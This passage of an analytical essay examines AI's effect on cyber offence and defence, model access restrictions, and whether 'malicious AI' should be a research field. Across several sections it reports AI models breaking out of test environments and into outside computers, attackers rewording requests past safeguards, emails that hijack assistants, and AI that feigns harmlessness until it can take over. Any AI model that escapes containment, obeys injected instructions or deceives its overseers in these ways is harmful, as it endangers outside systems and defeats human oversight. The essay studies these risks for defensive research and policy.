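When p is 10%, the attacker has 9. When better tools raise p to 50%, the attacker has 25, but at 90% the number falls back to 9 because the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds.

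This result depends on defenders repairing what they find. If they repair only a share r of it, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − r × p) usable flaws. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the open-source flaws it had disclosed. With r at 12%, the result is very different:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything | Usable flaws if they repair 12% |
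|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when p = 1/(2r). If r is below one half, this peak lies above 100%, which p can't reach, so better tools on both sides always help the attacker. In this model, defenders benefit from the later stage only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find.

The 12% will rise as maintainers work through reports that are only weeks old, and attackers don't use most of the flaws available to them. Still, the calculation suggests that AI can favour defenders of one program and attackers of another at the same time. Chrome's developers probably repair nearly every serious bug they confirm, while a library with one unpaid maintainer may take years to repair half of its own.

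Developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski warn about "vibe-coding", in which people with little programming experience have AI write their software and may not notice its mistakes. If flaws appear as fast as defenders remove them, the later stage, in which AI favors defenders, never comes. But AI could also help developers introduce fewer flaws, by checking code before its release or by proving that it lacks certain kinds of flaw.

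### Do restrictions on models buy time?

If defenders eventually gain the advantage, it makes sense to delay attackers' access to the best models until then. Developers have tried this in several ways.

AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. These safeguards now matter a great deal. OpenAI rates the cyber abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" under its own safety rules, and AISI's tests support that rating, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI still sells the model, with safeguards that were switched off for AISI's test. These safeguards probably stop most casual misuse, but a determined attacker can reword a request until one version works, unless the company closes the account first.

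Refusals also hurt defenders, who have little time during an attack to show that their requests are legitimate. During the July breach, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face with its defence. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Banning accounts is more selective than blocking single requests, because the developer can look at what a customer has done over weeks. But a banned attacker can buy access from someone else. Sophos found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The hacker who attacked Deere used both Claude Code and DeepSeek's models, so losing one account might not have ended the campaign. Bans still slow attackers down. The developer can also learn what attackers are trying to do from their activity before a ban, which isn't possible when criminals run a model on their own computers.

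Vetted access gives a strong model to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. This avoids the worst problem with refusals but tends to favour large organisations. A browser maker can get into a programme like Glasswing, while a firm with sixty employees probably won't apply, though it is more likely to take 30 days to install a patch. The smaller firm can benefit indirectly if the vetted companies repair the software it uses, but only once it installs their updates.

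Governments can also take away access to AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a reserve. The order was meant to reduce a security risk, but it would have left defenders worse off if their monitoring relied on one of those models.

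A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on accounts or filters, so any protection has to be in the model itself. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming can work out much of what an attack requires without being trained on descriptions of attacks. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material.

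Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that governments may need to restrict the distribution of powerful open-weight models because of the risk of widespread cyberattacks, Forlini reports. Others argue that open models help defenders more, and the Hugging Face case is good evidence that they give defenders some help. Defenders can run an open model without a supplier's permission and use it to examine confidential logs without sending them to another company, and a government order can't make it disappear. Attackers get the same advantages. The main difference from other kinds of access is that nobody can reverse an open release that turns out to be a mistake.

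A short delay before publishing weights would therefore be reasonable, provided that defenders have access to the model in the meantime and use it to make repairs. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, so restricting closed models alone can't give defenders much more time than that. Glasswing shows how little defenders may achieve in such a period. It began in April, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5.

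By then, about 4,460 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed still had no known patch. Maintainers had fixed about 100 a month between May and November. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the rest, even if nobody found another flaw. A few more months of restricted access would make little difference to that backlog. Money for maintainers, and AI tools that find flaws and also test and deliver patches, would probably protect more people.

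## Should malicious AI be a research field of its own?

Malicious AI probably doesn't need a separate discipline with its own journals and degrees. Computer security already deals with most of it, and criminology and AI safety deal with much of the rest. The case for a shared research programme is stronger, because a company that encounters an AI-enabled attack usually sees only part of it.

The answer depends partly on what "malicious AI" means. Researchers have used this phrase and similar ones for three different subjects:

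| Subject | Example | Main question | Who already studies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designed to harm | Agents built to enter enemy networks and copy themselves | What could such a system do, and how can others stop it? | Malware analysts and weapons specialists |
| Ordinary AI used to harm | The hacker whose coding agents broke into about 100 companies | Who does this, and how much does the AI help them? | Security researchers and criminologists |
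| AI that harms without anyone's intent | The models that broke into strangers' computers during tests | Why did the model do it, and what would have contained it? | AI safety researchers and security teams |

AI designed to harm is already in development. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the army wants agents that can infiltrate enemy networks, copy themselves and self-destruct with minimal human oversight. Such an agent would be malware to the owner of the network it attacked, even though the army would call it a weapon.

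The boundary between design and use isn't always clear. ARTEX, for example, began as a penetration testing tool before spies adopted it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals has partly designed a harmful system and partly misused an ordinary one.

Accidental harm fits least well in a field of malicious AI, since nobody involved is malicious. Security agencies already treat it as a matter for incident response. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, much like companies' existing plans for human intruders.

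### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

The argument for studying malicious AI separately goes back at least to Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and when:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) Someone builds a cyber weapon | (b) Someone hacks a safe system or orders it to do harm |
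| By mistake | (c) The designers give it the wrong goal | (d) It misunderstands a command |
| Environment | (e) People obtain a finished system from an unknown source | (f) A cosmic ray changes a crucial bit in its memory |
| Independently | (g) It becomes dangerous while improving itself | (h) It pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

Some of these are much more speculative than others. Yampolskiy's examples for (e) include an AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal. For (b), an attacker might reverse one sign in a medical system's goal, so that it tries to cause as many cases of cancer as possible instead of curing them.

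Yampolskiy argued that deliberate design is the most dangerous pathway and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of failure. But this shows only that the worst deliberate design is at least as bad as the worst accident. The expected harm also depends on how often each happens. Attackers also have reasons to avoid some failures. The GTG-1002 spies, for example, gained nothing from Claude's false results.

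A better reason to think it is hard to defend against AI designed to cause harm is that most AI safety methods need the developer's cooperation. A careful developer tests a system, trains it to accept correction and shuts it down if it misbehaves. A developer who wants the system to cause harm will do none of this, so other people have to stop it without the developer's help.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, adopted Yampolskiy's taxonomy as the starting point for classifying causes, partly because it was simple and widely cited. But the taxonomy's division by time fits some recent cases badly. It would class the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face as having become dangerous before deployment, even though the model had already harmed outsiders.

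Yampolskiy wanted more attention to deliberate harm but didn't ask for a new discipline. The paper calls AI safety research "a significant subfield of cybersecurity".

### The missing study of attacks

A year later, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) compared AI safety unfavourably with computer security in *Unethical Research*. Security researchers publish both attacks and defences, and those working on each learn from the other. AI safety researchers had published hundreds of papers on making safe machines, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none on how someone would make a malevolent one. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), also from that year, compares the study of malevolent AI to a doctor's study of how diseases spread.

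Pistono and Yampolskiy listed people who might want a malicious AI, including armies, criminals, doomsday cults and unethical safety researchers who might build one to justify their funding. They then reversed common safety advice to describe what a reckless developer might do, such as connecting an untested system to the internet, giving it unlimited personal data or putting it in charge of power stations. They also warned that a malicious group would try to prevent independent oversight and would benefit from keeping its code secret.

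But open code also lets less skilled people turn a safe system into a harmful one. Pistono and Yampolskiy admitted they didn't know how to prevent this. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem today.

The gap they described existed in 2016, but it has since closed for attacks that target or use language models. Greshake and colleagues, AISI and OpenAI have published work on such attacks without needing a separate research field.

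Pistono and Yampolskiy also complained that researchers were working on similar problems under different labels, such as "AI ethics", "Friendly AI" and "machine ethics", which made it harder to share results and win funding. That complaint still holds, and later attempts to define the field added more labels.

### Malicious use, AI crime and offensive AI

A 2017 workshop in Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It led to the best-known report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018). The report defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It leaves the study of unintended harm to AI safety researchers.

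*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage and colleagues, covers digital attacks, physical attacks such as armed drones, and political ones such as mass surveillance and propaganda. AI can make all of these cheaper and easier to repeat. But a phishing filter is no help against a drone, so a field covering all of them would share little technical knowledge. The first of the report's four research priorities is learning from the cybersecurity community. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to borrow methods such as red teaming and formal verification, and to work with security specialists.

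King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, argued more directly for a new area of research, proposing "AI-Crime" as a focus for future studies. When they searched academic databases in 2017, they found many papers about using AI to prevent crime but few about AI's part in committing it. The relevant work was scattered across law, computer science, psychology and robotics.

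One of their examples shows what lawyers and criminologists can add. In a simulated market, a trading program learned by trial and error to place orders that it would never carry out. The orders misled other traders, and the program kept placing them because they were profitable. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and market manipulation usually requires an intention to deceive, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would be guilty in a real market.

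King and colleagues discuss several ways to assign liability for crimes involving AI. If someone knowingly uses a program to commit a crime, a court can treat the program as that person's instrument. If nobody intended the crime, a developer or user might still be liable for recklessly exposing others to probable harm. If malice requires intent, this second case is AI crime but not malicious AI. *Crime facilitated and caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), a chapter in a literature review, makes the same distinction in its title.

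Security researchers more often write about "offensive AI", but they disagree about what it includes:

- *Graph of Effort* (2025) defines it as AI used to attack things that are not AI.
- *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) also includes attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data.
- *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes any AI system "designed or utilized" to attack, with deepfakes and autonomous weapons among its examples.

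Suppose a person, working without AI, hides an instruction in an email and hijacks a company's AI assistant. The survey counts this as offensive AI because the target is an AI system. The definition in *Graph of Effort* excludes the attack on the assistant, although it might include it if the hijacked assistant then attacked the company's file server. Two researchers using these different definitions could correctly measure how common "offensive AI" is and get very different answers.

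Lists of what AI can do for attackers also become outdated quickly. A survey by Mirsky and colleagues, first released in 2021 and revised in January 2023, identified 33 such abilities, in areas such as stealth, information gathering and exploit development. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), the survey found that AI mainly affected the early steps of an attack, because agents couldn't yet carry on without human supervision. Less than three years after the revision, GTG-1002's agents were doing most of the work of an intrusion.

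Researchers still haven't agreed on priorities. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) calls for a broader consensus and suggests judging projects partly by the United Nations' development goals. It applies these goals to agents that find software flaws and to malware that uses AI. The goals may help a funder decide whether a project is worthwhile, but they offer little guidance on detecting attacks.

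### Do AI-enabled attacks need new categories?

If AI attackers behaved in ways that security specialists could not describe, that would be a good argument for a new field. Guru and colleagues found some evidence of this in ATT&CK, which has a gap for AI systems that run the stages of an attack by themselves.

CISA's view that the techniques are unchanged can also be right. Suppose a person and an AI agent each steal a password, log in to a second machine and copy its files. Their actions have the same three labels in ATT&CK. But if the agent takes 40 seconds and the person takes two days, defenders need very different plans. The labels describe each step accurately but omit the speed and how one step led to the next.

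MITRE has begun to update the catalogue. Guru and colleagues used version 18, but MITRE had released version 19 in April 2026, about five weeks before they published. Version 19's new techniques include "Query Public AI Services" and "Generate Content", according to an analysis by Hermes Codex. These describe attackers using AI to research targets or write messages, rather than an AI agent running an attack. Version 20 added more AI techniques in October, but MITRE's summary doesn't specify whether any of them covers attacks run by agents.

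Guru and colleagues recommend adding categories to ATT&CK that cut across its existing tactics, and Anthropic has discussed this with MITRE. That would probably be enough, since specialists can add a way to record who or what chose each step without moving AI attacks into a separate catalogue. Keeping all attacks in one catalogue also makes it easier to compare those with and without AI, which is necessary to find out what the AI changed.

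MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It has made it easier for outsiders to propose new techniques and case studies, moved to monthly updates, and helped produce a first rapid report on an emerging incident (MITRE, 2026). This work within computer security partly addresses Pistono and Yampolskiy's complaint about scattered knowledge.

### Putting the evidence together

Evidence about an attack is often split among organizations, and that is harder to fix than a missing category. The AI developer and the victim each hold only part of the evidence, and a cloud company may hold a third part, the record of who rented the server. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the victim had the logs and OpenAI had the agents' messages.

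*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that developers report harmful agents in a standard format, and that a new exchange bring model and cloud providers together to detect and disrupt such agents. It also suggests using decoy systems to attract AI attackers and study how they behave.

Shared records would also help researchers estimate how many attackers nobody has caught. Suppose one developer has caught 100 attackers, another has caught 80, and 20 people are on both lists. The second developer caught 20% of the attackers that the first one knew about. If it also caught 20% of all attackers, then its 80 imply a total of

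80 ÷ 0.20 = 400.

Together, the two developers have caught 160, so about 240 would remain undetected. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, and criminologists have used the method to study people who avoid official records.

The estimate depends on strong assumptions. Careless attackers are easier for both developers to catch, which makes the estimate too low, while attackers who use only one company's models make it too high. The developers must also recognise the same person under different names. Researchers could test some of these assumptions with records from several companies, but a developer with only its own list can't make the estimate at all.

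A new academic discipline wouldn't by itself give researchers access to companies' records, because companies could refuse them as easily as they refuse security researchers now. Researchers need an agreement on access more than they need a new discipline. Companies also have legitimate reasons for caution, since the records may contain victims' passwords, customers' private conversations and methods that other criminals could copy.

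### Must defenders build attackers?

Some researchers think the field should do more than study attacks. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue as follows:

1. AI agents make attempts so cheap that an attacker can profit even if most of them fail.
2. Refusals, filters and account checks don't stop someone who controls an open-weight model.
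3. Such attacks will therefore happen, and defenders can't predict them by studying flaws alone.
4. Defenders should build strong attacking agents first and learn from them under controlled conditions.

They propose keeping the agents in monitored cyber ranges without access to the public internet. The strongest agents would face the tightest restrictions. Researchers would turn the agents' discoveries into patches, tests and separate defensive agents, and release only those.

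Events since February have supported the first two steps. Zhuo and colleagues argued that unreliability would not stop criminals from adopting AI agents, because cheap tools spread even when they are imperfect. The ARTEX campaigns suggest they were right.

OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is a good example of the proposed research. It supports building attackers that target AI systems, because developers can use the results in training. Defenders of ordinary software already know of more flaws than they can repair, so a stronger attacker might only add to that backlog unless it also helped them decide which flaws to fix first.

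The case for training specialised hacking agents has also weakened because general-purpose models have become better at hacking. In February, the best score on one test of exploiting real vulnerabilities was 12.5%, and Zhuo and colleagues described agents trained to find zero-days as underexplored. By December, the general-purpose Astra models could break into Zero Energy. Defenders can now learn what a strong attacker can do by testing such a model, without training one for the purpose.

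Their safety plan also depends on cyber ranges that agents can't leave. The 2026 break-ins showed that leading companies had failed to build them reliably. It also isn't easy to make an agent that only defends. To find the cause of a flaw and test a repair, an agent needs much of the knowledge an attacker would need to exploit it.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that realistic attack data are scarce and that AI agents still use specialist security tools poorly. They conclude that machine learning and security researchers must work closely together, which is a reason to train people in both subjects rather than move them into a separate field.

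### Is intent a good way to divide the work?

A field of malicious AI would group cases by what people intended, which helps courts but often doesn't help someone whose network is under attack. For example, Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion on its servers whether or not a criminal was behind it.

Developers also have to act without knowing what a user intends. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced person who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Although that person meant no harm, the developer still needs to notice the exploit because someone else could use it.

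Intent matters more for prevention. The threat of prison may deter a criminal but not a model, which developers may instead correct with better training. King and colleagues therefore recommend long-term studies of offenders and victims, and research on how criminal groups organise themselves. Investigators can learn from security logs that an intruder used an AI agent, but not why the intruder took up crime or whether cheaper tools attracted new people to it.

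Those are questions for criminology, which has methods for answering them and long experience with offenders who lie. The most useful step would be to let criminologists work with security teams. A separate discipline might draw the few people who understand both AI and security away from the teams that need them.

### What should researchers publish?

Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted AI researchers to publish attacks, as security researchers do. But they withheld any detail that would help criminals, was not obvious and could not be fixed quickly, and they asked others to publish solutions before publishing dangerous code. Deciding what to do is difficult when there is no solution.

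Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to decide. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often held for software flaws but might not apply to AI.

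They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, and whether attackers can use it. They ask the same about defenders, as well as whether a good defence exists and how much it costs to spread. By this test, publishing a software flaw usually favours defenders, because the vendor can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates can deliver it.

Disclosure works less well when a weakness is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which works because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen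 misuse more often than publishing software flaws does.

Flaws in AI systems range from easy to impossible to repair, so no single rule suits them all. Their framework suggests something like this:

| Finding | How easily can anyone fix it? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in an agent's list of safe commands | The vendor can correct the software | Full details, once users have the update |
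| A prompt that jailbreaks a hosted model | The developer can block it quickly, but similar prompts may work | The method after the block, with a measured success rate |
| Prompt injection in general | Nobody has a complete fix, but products can limit the damage | The danger and the defences, with few ready-made attacks |
| A cheap way to bring out dangerous skills in an open-weight model | Nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded | A general warning, with details only for vetted researchers |

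Prompt injection shows why it is sometimes right to publish an attack that has no complete fix. The basic attack is so simple that criminals would have found it anyway, and developers could design safer products only if they knew about it. Whether to publish Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot was a harder decision because Microsoft had no complete fix, but users who learned of it could at least avoid giving Copilot documents from strangers.

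Better AI changes the calculation in two opposite ways. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication helps most those attackers who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it. If everyone who could make the discovery could also use it, their share is the percentage who can apply it minus the percentage who could discover it. With invented numbers:

| | Could apply it | Could discover it | Gain from publication |
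|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AI turns descriptions into working attacks | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| AI also makes most discoveries | 95% | 90% | 5% |

Publication is most dangerous in the middle row. Google's discovery of exploit_agent suggests that some attackers have reached that stage for software flaws. The usual argument for disclosing software flaws is therefore weaker than it was in 2020, especially for programs whose users update slowly. It is still good where nearly everyone gets the patch within a day.

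Brundage and colleagues suggested sharing some results only with trusted organisations that met security and ethical standards, rather than publishing everything or nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December, when they confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses but withheld the methods. Withholding them gave defenders time, but it also means outside experts can't check which systems are in danger.

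Accidental harm needs a slightly different rule. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the technology itself is defective, its makers can repair it, sometimes before they release it. A detailed account of why a model broke out of a test can help every developer build better tests. It would help criminals much less, provided it left out the exploits the model used.

### Three ways to organise the research

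These arguments leave three realistic arrangements:

| | New discipline | Branch of computer security | Shared programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | What do all malicious uses of AI have in common? | How do attacks work, and what stops them? | How common are the attacks, who is behind them, and which measures reduce them? |
| Methods | A mixture from machine learning, law and social science | Red teaming, malware analysis and cyber ranges | Joint tests, combined records and studies of offenders |
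| Data | Mostly published cases | What each company or laboratory collects | Records from many companies, for approved researchers |
| Training | New degrees | More machine learning in security courses | Placements in one another's teams |
| Main weakness | Little technical knowledge that all its subjects share | Too little attention to offenders and the law | Dependence on companies' cooperation |

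A shared research programme could help establish whether closing attackers' accounts reduces the number of attacks. A developer can see that an attacker has gone, but not whether the same person has moved to another company's model. Researchers with only published reports would know even less. A shared programme could follow the attacker across several companies' records and check for later victims. Criminologists could then compare the results with what they know about other offenders who lose a tool or a supplier.

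Such a programme needs strict rules. Researchers could work with the records on secure computers, as many already do with medical or tax data, and take away only totals that identify nobody. An independent body should decide who gets access, because the companies could favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass them. The companies might also contribute only their successes, so governments may eventually have to require some reports.

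Security researchers can continue to study the attacks themselves whether or not malicious AI becomes its own field, but AI safety researchers are better placed to find out why a model breaks into a computer without being asked to.

A new speciality might still become necessary if the makers of malicious AI develop methods that neither malware analysts nor AI safety researchers can explain. The closest example so far is backdoors that no efficient test can find, because the problem exists only if the person who trains the model is dishonest. But cryptographers worked out the theory of these backdoors using definitions and proofs they already had.
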